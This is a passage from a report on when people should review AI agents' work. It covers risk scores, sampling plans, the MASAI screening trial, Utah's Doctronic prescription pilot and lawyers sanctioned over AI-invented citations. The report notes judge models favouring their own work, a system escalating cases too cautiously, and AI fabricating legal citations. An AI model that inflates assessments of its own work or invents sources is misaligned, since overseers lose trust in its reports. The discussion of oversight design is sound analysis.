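**Disagreement between runs.** The firm could have the agent prepare each claim five times and flag any claim in which the sums differ. This should catch random errors, but not a date that the agent misreads every time. Kaddour and colleagues didn't test repeated runs, but they did compare the three models' forecasts of success or failure. Agreement was weak evidence that a forecast was right, even though the models came from different developers. Before the work began, all three made the same forecast on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. After bug hunts, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

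The reviewing agents in that study were judge models built on the same model as the agent that did the work. Judges from other developers were also overconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex favoured its own work by 23 percentage points, while Gemini favoured GPT's work over its own by 19 points.

**The record of the run.** A model's stated confidence may leave out useful information about how the work went. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) of Salesforce trained a simple statistical model on features of the agent's whole run. They report that it beat strong baselines on eight benchmarks, both at ranking runs and at giving accurate probabilities. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) instead used the model's internal states, the numerical values it computes as it works. On tasks in three programming languages, these states predicted success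 better than signals taken from the model's text. But the models were small and open, and a law firm that uses a commercial model through a vendor usually can't see its internal states.

Both methods could look better than they are if a firm tests them on all its work at once. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* warns that a pooled result mixes the ability to predict failure with differences in task difficulty and progress. A method that always ranks court claims as riskier than reminders might do well overall but not be able to tell a good claim from a bad one. The firm should therefore test each method separately on each type of document.

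The firm can also set fixed rules that send a document to the solicitor whenever the sum exceeds £10,000, the client is new or the debtor has replied. These rules don't depend on the model's confidence, and the solicitor can explain them to a regulator. A large sum raises the loss from an error but not necessarily its probability, while the firm has little evidence about the error rate for a new client's documents. None of these rules would catch a misread date on a £400 invoice from a regular client if the debtor hasn't replied.

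Turan's risk scores combined rules with a language model's judgement, but the actions were deliberately difficult, and catching every dangerous one meant escalating nearly every safe one too. When Turan penalized releasing the worst actions 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. People may also disagree about what needs review. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the pragmatic one considered 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one considered 45 safe. A firm should write down what counts as risky before it tunes a score to detect it.

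### When the person is the weaker judge

Chow's rule is based on how likely the machine is to be wrong. Researchers working on "learning to defer" also consider how well the person would do. They train software on past cases for which they know the machine's answer, the person's answer and the right one. The software then sends a case to the person only when the person is likely to improve the result.

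For a reviewer, this means using separate detection and false correction rates for each kind of document:

*p*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ − (1 − *p*ᵢ) × *f*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ > *c*

Suppose that 10% of claims with several part-payments contain a wrong sum. The solicitor has the bank records, catches 80% of these errors and spoils nothing. With a loss of £2,000 per error, each review prevents an average loss of £160. Now suppose that 20% of claims involving consumer law contain a mistake, but the solicitor rarely practises in that area, catches only 20% of the mistakes and spoils 10% of the correct claims. Each review prevents £80 of losses and causes £160. (All these rates are invented.)

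A risk score would put the consumer-law claims at the top of the solicitor's pile, but the solicitor's review would make them worse on average. Releasing them unread would be cheaper, but hard to defend when one in five is wrong. The firm should send them to a specialist or stop using the agent for them.

Turan notes that most of this research assumes the expert's ability doesn't change. One exception is the FALCON system, which models the expert's growing fatigue. Another system, DeCCaF, keeps each expert's error rate fixed but limits how many cases each one receives. A small firm would find it harder to get the data. It would need many documents that both the agent and the solicitor had judged and that had known right answers. If the solicitor left, the firm would have to start again with the replacement.

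### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal methods can set a cut-off without assuming that the scores are accurate probabilities. The firm first collects the risk scores of documents it knows to be faulty. If it has 99 such documents and flags every new document that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest of them, the next faulty document has at most a 10% chance of going unflagged.

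If the new faulty document comes from the same kind of cases as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the lowest ten fall below the cut-off.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 99 documents the firm might have collected, so an unlucky firm could miss 15% of errors instead of 10%. It also applies to faulty documents as a whole, so the cut-off might miss far more errors for one type of client than for another. If new documents no longer resemble the old ones after a vendor's update, the guarantee no longer holds. Even when a document is flagged, the solicitor may still miss the error.

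The guarantee also doesn't limit how many documents the firm must read. With the weak score described earlier, the firm would have to flag about 780 of the 1,000 documents to catch 90% of the errors. Setting a conformal threshold can show how poor a score is, but it can't make a poor score useful.

Collecting 99 faulty documents would take more than five months, because the solicitor catches only 18 a month while reading everything. The collection would also leave out every error the solicitor can't see. If those errors tend to get low scores, the firm will set its cut-off too high and miss more than 10% of errors, even though its calculation is correct. A smaller set of documents that several people have checked thoroughly would be better, but it would need to include at least nine faulty ones for the firm to get the 10% guarantee.

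### Risk scores in breast screening

A Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested using risk scores to decide how many people should review each case. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth.

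Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the radiologists could see the scores. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images, but the radiologists were told to display these marks only at the end of their reading. When the software failed to analyse a mammogram, which happened 342 times, the woman received the standard two readings. The debt-claim firm should likewise send any document without a score to the solicitor.

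The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), followed the women for at least two years to count interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one.

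| | Readers assigned by risk score | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers against 93, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the new method was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that none of the published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

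This is strong evidence for using a score to allocate a second reader, but weaker evidence for leaving low-risk cases unread, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram. The workload fell because the starting point was two readers per mammogram. If the debt-claim firm copied the design and gave a second reading to the riskiest tenth, it would do 1,100 readings a month instead of 1,000. The trial also introduced the scores and the marks together, so the marks may have contributed more to finding the extra cancers than the way the scores allocated readers.

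*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a separate study of past cases, found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the figure for screen-detected cancers to 93.5% but left the figure for interval cancers almost unchanged, at 44.5%. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at the time of screening. Even so, a firm that tests its risk score only on errors its solicitor has already caught could see the score improve while it still misses the errors that the solicitor misses.

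### Confidence thresholds at work

Some companies already use confidence scores to decide which of an agent's outputs people see. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams, seven of which had a judge model rate each final response from their live agents. The system automatically accepted responses rated above a set threshold and sent the rest to an expert for review. People also checked a random sample of the high-confidence responses, for example 5%, which can reveal errors that the threshold lets through.

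Thresholds usually supplemented human review. Of the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people, 52% on a judge model, and 39% on both. In addition, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, which limited their opportunity to make unnoticed errors.

Pan and colleagues don't report how many errors got past the thresholds, so their study shows that companies use this method but doesn't show that it works. They also found some of the teams through their own professional networks, and the interviews date from 2025. Many teams would struggle to measure the errors themselves. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, learns about mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Another team took months to write roughly 40 test scenarios with known solutions, then six more months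 to reach about 100.

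## When can full review give way to sampling?

The debt-claim solicitor can't read 1,000 documents a month and may hope to stop once the agent has proved reliable. Before cutting back on review, the firm has to know how much it can conclude from a run of documents with no errors found. If the solicitor reads 250 in a row and finds nothing wrong, that is a good sign, but an agent that makes errors in 1% of its documents would still produce such a run about 8% of the time.

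### What a clean run proves

If an agent's error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of *n* clean documents in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Any worse agent would manage such a run less than one time in 20. Solving for *p* gives a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three:

upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The bound is 1.2% for 250 clean documents, and halving it takes twice as many clean documents. If the solicitor finds one error among the 250, the bound rises to 1.9%, and two errors raise it to 2.5%.

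These calculations assume that the reviewer finds every error. A reviewer who catches 60% finds errors at a rate of 0.6 × *p*, so the bound becomes 3/(0.6 × *n*), or 2% for 250 documents. That is just under the 2.1% at which the firm's review stops paying for itself. If the reviewer catches only 20%, the bound is 6%. A reviewer who approves everything unread will report a clean run for any agent, so the firm needs an estimate of the detection rate, for example from planted errors, before it can interpret a clean run.

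The bound also depends on the number of documents checked, not on their share of the total. If a firm checks 10% of 1,000 documents and finds no errors, the bound is 3%, even if the reviewer catches every error. If it checks 10% of 100 documents and finds none, the bound is about 26%. A small firm that copies a large firm's percentage will therefore learn much less, and may have to combine several months of checks. A lawyer who tests a tool on a subset of its work, as the ABA's Opinion 512 allows, could use the rule of three to decide how large the subset should be.

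### Acceptance sampling

Factories use similar arithmetic, called acceptance sampling, to decide whether to accept a batch of parts. They decide in advance how many parts to check and how many bad ones to tolerate. The debt-claim firm might check 60 random documents and end full review only if all 60 are right. An agent with a 5% error rate would pass about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰), but an agent with a 1% error rate, whose work the firm could accept without full review, would fail about 45% of the time.

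A larger sample that allows some errors is less likely to fail the good agent. The table shows each agent's chance of passing if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

| Rule | 1% error rate | 3% error rate | 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 documents, no errors | 55% | 16% | 5% |
| 93 documents, at most one error | 76% | 23% | 5% |
| 181 documents, at most four errors | 96% | 37% | 5% |

All three rules stop the 5% agent equally well, but the larger samples are more likely to pass the 3% agent, which the firm should keep reviewing. The firm should design its rule around its own break-even rate. It would have to check about 300 documents to stop a 3% agent 95% of the time while tolerating four errors. A 1% agent would then pass about 81% of the time.

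These figures also get worse with a real reviewer, who misses some errors. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, an agent with a 5% error rate appears to have a 3% rate, so it would pass the 60-document test 16% of the time instead of 5%.

### Dodge's continuous plan

Acceptance sampling suits a batch, but the agent never stops producing documents. In 1943, Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a plan for goods that come off a production line continuously:

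1. Check every item until *i* in a row are clean.
2. Then check only a random fraction, *f*.
3. As soon as a check finds a bad item, go back to checking everything.

If the reviewer's detection rate is *d*, the share of documents that the reviewer reads in the long run is

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *pd*)^*i*)

Suppose the firm requires 100 clean documents in a row and then reads one in ten. With the running example's reviewer and costs, the average monthly results would be:

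| Agent's error rate | Share read under the plan | Cost of the plan | Cost of reading everything | Cost of reading nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | £22,200 | £33,000 | £20,000 |
| 3% | 41% | £55,500 | £49,000 | £60,000 |
| 5% | 70% | £75,500 | £65,000 | £100,000 |

Dodge's plan is never the cheapest option, because Deming's all-or-none rule still holds for any steady error rate. But a firm can use Dodge's plan without knowing the error rate, which it would need to apply Deming's rule. The plan costs at most £10,500 more than the best choice in the table, while a firm that reads nothing because it wrongly believes it has a good agent could lose £35,000 a month.

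If the reviewer catches every error, Dodge's plan also ensures that in the long run no more than about 1.1% of released documents would be wrong, however bad the agent became, because a very bad agent would almost never get out of full review. That limit no longer holds if the reviewer misses 40% of errors. With an agent that gets 5% of documents wrong, 2.9% of documents would then go out wrong.

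A run of 100 is also too easy for a mediocre agent. With this reviewer, the 3% agent would take about 290 documents on average, or roughly nine days' work, to reach 100 apparently clean ones in a row. If the firm required 250 in a row, the 3% agent would need more than 5,000 documents on average, while a 1% agent would need about 580. Requiring the longer run therefore adds a few hundred reviews for a good agent and keeps a mediocre one under full review for months.

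Under the plan, a rise in errors can also go unnoticed for some time. If an agent's error rate rises to 3% while the solicitor is reading one document in ten, the agent will produce an average of about 560 documents before the solicitor finds an error. By then, about 16 faulty documents will have gone out.

### When a sample misleads

The formulas treat errors as independent, but real errors often come in groups. One client may send nothing but blurred scans, or a court may change its fee so that every later claim is wrong. If documents from the same client tend to share their faults, a sample of *n* documents with *m* from each client is worth only about

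*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between errors in documents from the same client. For 250 documents from 25 clients, with a correlation of 0.2, that comes to about 89. The bound is then roughly 3.4% instead of 1.2%. The firm can reduce this problem by spreading its sample over more clients, document types and weeks.

Rare but grave errors are harder to rule out. If one document in 1,000 contains a ruinous mistake, a run of 250 will include no such mistake about 78% of the time. Showing that these mistakes occur in fewer than one document in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean documents, or two and a half years of the firm's output. So a firm can't rely on sampling for an error it could not tolerate even once. It has to take tasks that risk such an error away from the agent, or keep a person or a fixed software check on every case.

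A clean run is also evidence only about the agent that produced it. When a vendor replaces the model, the firm has no clean documents from the new one. The firm could rerun old cases with known answers before switching, which is quicker than starting again, but this doesn't test the new model on what clients will send next. The caseload can also change while the model stays the same. An agent that handled builders' invoices well may do badly when the firm takes on a gym that is chasing members for unpaid fees.

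Finally, the sample has to be random. If the solicitor picks documents that look quick to read, the sample will understate the agent's error rate. A sample chosen by risk score finds more errors per hour but overstates the overall rate, so a firm that uses scores should also check some documents at random.

### What should bring full review back

The firm should write down its reasons for restoring full review before it starts sampling. By the time one of them arises, the solicitor will have filled the spare hours with other work, and everyone will have an incentive to call the error a one-off. Reasonable triggers include:

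- a fatal error, whether the solicitor, a client or a court finds it
- more errors in the monthly sample than the firm has agreed to tolerate
- a change to the agent's model, instructions, tools or sources of data
- a new type of client or document, or a change in the law that affects the documents
- a fall in the share of planted errors that the reviewer catches
- an unexplained change in the agent's behaviour, such as a sudden drop in the cases it escalates.

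The firm needs to set how many errors in a monthly sample will restore full review. Suppose the solicitor reads 100 random documents a month and catches 60% of errors. If 1% of the agent's documents contain an error, the solicitor would find at least one in 45% of months, so restoring full review after any error would cause frequent false alarms. Waiting for two errors would cut the false alarms to about one month in eight. But if the agent's error rate tripled, the solicitor would find two or more errors in only 54% of months. The firm could act on one fatal error or two correctable ones, which gives the worst mistakes more weight.

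Full review can be limited to the kind of work where the error occurred. If the agent misread a scan, for example, the solicitor can start by reviewing every claim based on scans, then return to sampling those claims after a new clean run. The firm should also go back through the unread documents of the same kind, because one error found in a one-in-ten sample suggests that about nine similar errors may have gone out.

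### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has a contract that provides for a move from full review to sampling. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to ask an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew their prescriptions. The system verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and checks it against a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit the guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

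Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before a renewal goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

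Sources disagree about whether the first 250 reviews were a single total or a count for each medication class. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which draws on a Politico report, describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions "in each medication class". The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and doesn't mention classes. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also says 250 patients. The agreement sorts its 192 drugs into nine classes, so a separate count for each class would have required 2,250 reviews.

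Even if physicians found nothing wrong, reviewing 250 patients would provide little evidence about most of the drugs. With one request each, the sample would average 1.3 patients per drug and 28 per class. The upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% for the whole system but about 10% for an average class. If one patient in 500 takes a particular drug, there is a 61% chance that none of the 250 would ask for it.

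The number of approvals is smaller still. If the system recommends renewal in 72% of cases, as it did in the first five months, 250 patients would produce about 180 approvals. The upper bound on the rate of wrong approvals would then be 1.7% if physicians catch every wrong approval, or 2.8% if they catch 60%. After all 1,250 patients, the bound would fall to about 0.3% with the same perfect detection, but the average drug would still have fewer than five approvals.

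Reviewing the second group afterwards produces the same kind of evidence but protects those patients less. With a 90-day supply of a familiar drug, a physician can prevent most of the harm from a mistake if they find it the next day, but not if they find it a month later. The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews, though the state said in an April 2026 letter that they take place soon after the prescription is issued.

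The agreement also sets no passing scores for the measures it lists for each phase, which include how often the system approves a request and how often physicians agree with the system. It doesn't specify what would trigger a return to full review either, although the state can end the agreement at any time.

#### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results that the state published in May. Out of every 100 requests:

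| The system's decision | The physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | Agreed (91%) | About 66 |
| | Wanted more information (9%) | About 6 |
| Escalated to a physician (28) | Agreed (69%) | About 19 |
| | Considered it overly cautious (31%) | About 9 |

A second physician reviewed the recommendations for which the first had wanted more information, and often considered the renewal appropriate. When approval by either physician counted, agreement rose from 91% to 97%. This method can only raise the figure, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. A fairer test would have sent the second physician a random sample from both groups.

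The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might have no way of knowing. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, and without that number nobody can calculate a bound. The state has since started an independent review.

How often physicians agree with the system may also be too imprecise a measure for deciding when sampling can replace full review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the system about as often as with each other. That is partly reassuring, because the disagreements look like ordinary differences of opinion. But if two physicians disagree on several cases in every hundred, agreement rates can't show whether the system makes a serious error in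 one case in a hundred. The state would need to look at what was wrong in each disputed case.

About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that neither the company nor the public had told the state of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians on a published risk scale, and none came out above "minor-to-moderate". These results are encouraging for a small pilot, but because physicians could stop a bad renewal, they are weak evidence about what would happen without physician review.

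#### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians raised a similar concern about renewals that no physician reviews when they are made.

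The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every refill, and that the system would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase. This is a good defence of the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later ones, when the physician's review will come too late or not at all for most patients.

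The state made a better argument two weeks later in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Officials pointed out that conventional renewals often get little individual attention, because a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. So the fair comparison is with the review patients get now, which may be much less careful than the one the board described.

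But the memorandum also concedes much of the board's case. The pharmacy database records which drugs a patient received, but not blood tests, blood pressure or a recent diagnosis. This missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. Officials recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their health records or have a free telehealth appointment.

They also proposed different rules for different drugs. Flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, should come off the list. Patients on certain blood thinners should answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a physician after about 90 days. If any answer is worrying, the case should go to a physician. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, the system should have a recent blood test on file. These checks make more sense than counting all 192 drugs together, because a clean record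 with allergy tablets doesn't show that the system can safely refill a blood thinner. By November, the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

#### Where the pilot stands

Doctronic was still in its first phase after seven months, Fierce Healthcare reported. In July, the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). But in October, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, still described a physician approving every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the system by then, or the state had extended full review beyond the agreement's required count, which would be a sensible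 use of its powers.

Accounts of the second phase also differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every case for the next 1,000 patients. Unless the state has amended the agreement in writing, its stricter requirement applies.

A change to the system could matter more than the date of the next phase. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates too cautiously. That could help patients, but the newly approved cases would be the borderline ones, about which earlier approvals would provide little evidence. The company also hopes to add more drugs. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor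 makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the original received. Restarting the count after each such change would address this problem, at least for the affected drugs and types of case.

Utah has changed the terms in later pilots. One lets a company called Legion renew some psychiatric prescriptions, and another lets Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

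| Pilot | Reviewed before release | Reviewed afterwards | Later sampling | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, 192 drugs | 250 patients | 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No number in the agreement |
| Legion, psychiatric drugs | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla, eight acne treatments | 100 patients | 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month | None reported |

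The Utah Department of Commerce gives the thresholds for Legion, and TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* adds that incidents will also trigger audits. Requiring more than 98% agreement on 250 requests allows at most four disagreements. If physicians disagreed with a system 1% of the time, it would have about an 89% chance of passing. If they disagreed 3% of the time, the chance would be about 13%. Doctronic's 91% would have failed, as would its 97% after the second opinion.

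However, even a flawless system would probably miss this mark if physicians reviewing psychiatric renewals disagree with each other as often as Doctronic's did. Reviewers who know this may start to give the system the benefit of the doubt. It would be better to have physicians decide separately what they would do, then count only the disagreements that could harm a patient.

Nolla's sample is smaller, but it covers only eight creams and gels, which carry less risk. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews, so the company isn't the only judge of its own system. Two other pilots that HealthDay describes need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Requiring approval is safer than reducing oversight after a fixed number of patients, provided the regulators have a standard to apply.

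### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law's founder also started with full review and planned to move to risk-based sampling. It is unclear whether the firm has made that move or how many clean documents would have been enough.

The firm had also made sampling easier before it opened by limiting what the system could do. The SRA announced that the system would not be able to propose case law, where language models are particularly likely to invent things. A sample can easily miss a rare and embarrassing error like a made-up case, so removing the task was a better safeguard than checking a tenth of the results. The system also handles small claims, which in England are generally limited to £10,000, and that limit caps the direct loss from most errors.

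If the founder moves to sampling, he would be wise to do it separately for each kind of document. Several hundred clean reminder letters would be good evidence about reminder letters but little evidence about trial papers, which are rarer and more varied. The firm might take years to collect a useful sample of those.

### Sampling in document disclosure

Courts have accepted sampling for more than a decade in the process by which each side in a lawsuit must give the other its relevant documents, called disclosure in England and discovery in the United States. A large lawsuit may involve millions of documents. Lawyers label some as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from the labels and sorts the rest.

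In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), US Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved this method for a collection of about three million documents. At the end, lawyers were to read a random sample of 2,399 documents the software had rejected, to see whether it had missed anything important. The English High Court approved similar software in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), a case with about 3.1 million documents.

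A sample of 2,399 documents is far larger than any in the Utah agreement, but the collection being sampled is also larger. If none of the sampled documents were relevant, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.125% on the share of relevant documents, so three million rejected documents could still include up to 3,750 relevant ones. Courts can accept this because the rules call for a reasonable and proportionate search, and because people who read every document also miss relevant ones. The case for individual review is stronger when an error could give a patient the wrong drug or get someone sued for a debt they never owed.

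Disclosure is also statistically easier to sample because the set of documents is fixed, so nobody has to guess whether next month's will be similar. The other side has a strong incentive to look for weaknesses in the method and can challenge it in court. In the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation in Illinois, the 2018 protocol also required the lawyer checking the final sample to work without knowing how each document had previously been classified, whereas Doctronic's physicians could see the recommendations they were reviewing.

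The debt-claim firm could adopt two of these practices with little extra work. For some of the sampled claims, the solicitor could work out the sum from the client's records before seeing the agent's figure. The solicitor could also open a random selection of the emails the agent treated as irrelevant, because a dispute or part-payment that it overlooked is more likely to appear there than in the finished claims.

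## Who answers when reviewed work is still wrong?

Even a careful review misses some errors. The solicitor in the invented debt-claim example reads every document and still releases 12 faulty ones a month, and would release more by checking only a sample. When a client or a judge finds one, somebody has to explain it and somebody has to pay. In April 2026, a law firm with far more reviewers than in that example had to explain such errors.

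### The Sullivan & Cromwell filing

Sullivan & Cromwell is a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers. On 9 April it filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court on behalf of the people winding up Prince Global Holdings, a company at the centre of an alleged international fraud. Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side, found the mistakes and told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026).

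Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, learned of the problem on a Thursday. He phoned Boies Schiller the next day to apologise and wrote to the judge on Saturday, 18 April. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) quotes his letter at length. The firm's manual told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that lawyers also had to complete two training modules before they could use AI tools, and that the firm tracked who had done so. A separate review of citations should have caught any errors that the AI policies did not prevent.

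Dietderich admitted that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policies on this motion and that the second review had missed the invented citations. He attached about 40 corrections, covering the motion, the petition, two other motions and some declarations. Not all of these were for AI errors. Dietderich attributed some of the errors to people, and some corrections only changed the style of a reference. He said the firm had found no AI-related errors in its other filings in the case.

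The verification standard for court briefs described earlier would have caught most of the serious errors:

| Error | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | Search for the name and reference in a full database |
| A wrong volume or page number | Open the reference and see whether the right passage is there |
| A quotation that is not in the case | Compare it word for word with the decision |
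| A misquoted section of the Bankruptcy Code | Compare it word for word with the current statute |
| A misdescribed authority | A lawyer reads the cited passage and the text around it |

The fourth check is new, because the earlier standard covered only cases. An assistant with a database subscription could do every check except the last. The firm's instruction to verify everything was stricter than any of these checks, but a lawyer could break it without leaving any record of it. If the reviewer had been required to record the page where they found each quotation, the invented case would have left a blank that somebody had to explain before filing.

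Joe Patrice of Above the Law suspects that people review work less critically when they join an AI-assisted process late, although he doesn't know how automated the firm's work was. His suspicion would fit the experiments on automation bias. The reviewers may also have had too little time, because the motion was an emergency one. Legal Cheek reported that the firm had not disclosed which lawyers were responsible, so the partner who wrote the letter answered for the work publicly.

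### More than 2,000 court decisions

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up. It held 1,455 cases in May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company. It grew by about five cases a day over that period, though some additions may be older decisions.

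Lawyers are a minority of the people in the database. Vaquill counted 885 US entries involving people without lawyers and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, since the database also includes warnings and orders to explain. The median amount is $3,000 among entries that give one, including both fines and awards of the other side's costs.

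Nobody can turn these counts into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. The counts may have grown partly because opponents and judges now know what to look for. The database also provides little information about the errors that matter most in the debt-claim example, such as a misread invoice date, because a court that finds one will probably treat it as an ordinary mistake and never ask whether an agent made it.

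*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, examines 114 US cases from the database that involved lawyers. The cases run up to October 2025, six months before Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. Of the 129 firms and public bodies involved, half were sole practitioners and another 40% were firms with two to 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn points to busy caseloads and limited support, and a sole practitioner has no colleague to give a second reading. But the US has many small firms, and the study doesn't account for how many court filings small and large firms each make, so it can't show that small firms are more likely to file an invented case.

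### Three lawyers and no check

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama divided responsibility among people who had handled the same document. Butler Snow, a large law firm, was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. It filed two motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT, and the prisoner's lawyers spotted them.

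| Who | Part in the motions | What they checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Cranford | Drafted, signed and filed both | Grammar and typing errors in his supervisor's changes | Sanctions |
| Matthew Reeves, partner | Reviewed both drafts and added the citations | None of the citations | Sanctions |
| William Lunsford, head of the practice group | Let his name appear on both | Did not read one, and briefly scanned the other | Sanctions |
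| Two other lawyers | Names on one motion each, no part in the work | Nothing | No sanction |
| Butler Snow | Had warned its lawyers and required them to verify AI output | Not applicable | No sanction |

Cranford's supervisor, Reeves, added the false citations during review while trying to improve the drafts, which makes this a real case of false correction. Cranford left them in because he didn't normally check a supervisor's citations. Lunsford didn't check them because Reeves had already reviewed the draft. Two partners had nominally supervised the motions, but each lawyer relied on a check that nobody had made.

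Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. She held Cranford responsible because he had signed the motions and even a spot check would have exposed the problem. She held Lunsford responsible because he led the group, his name was on the motions, and he had never required anyone to verify citations.

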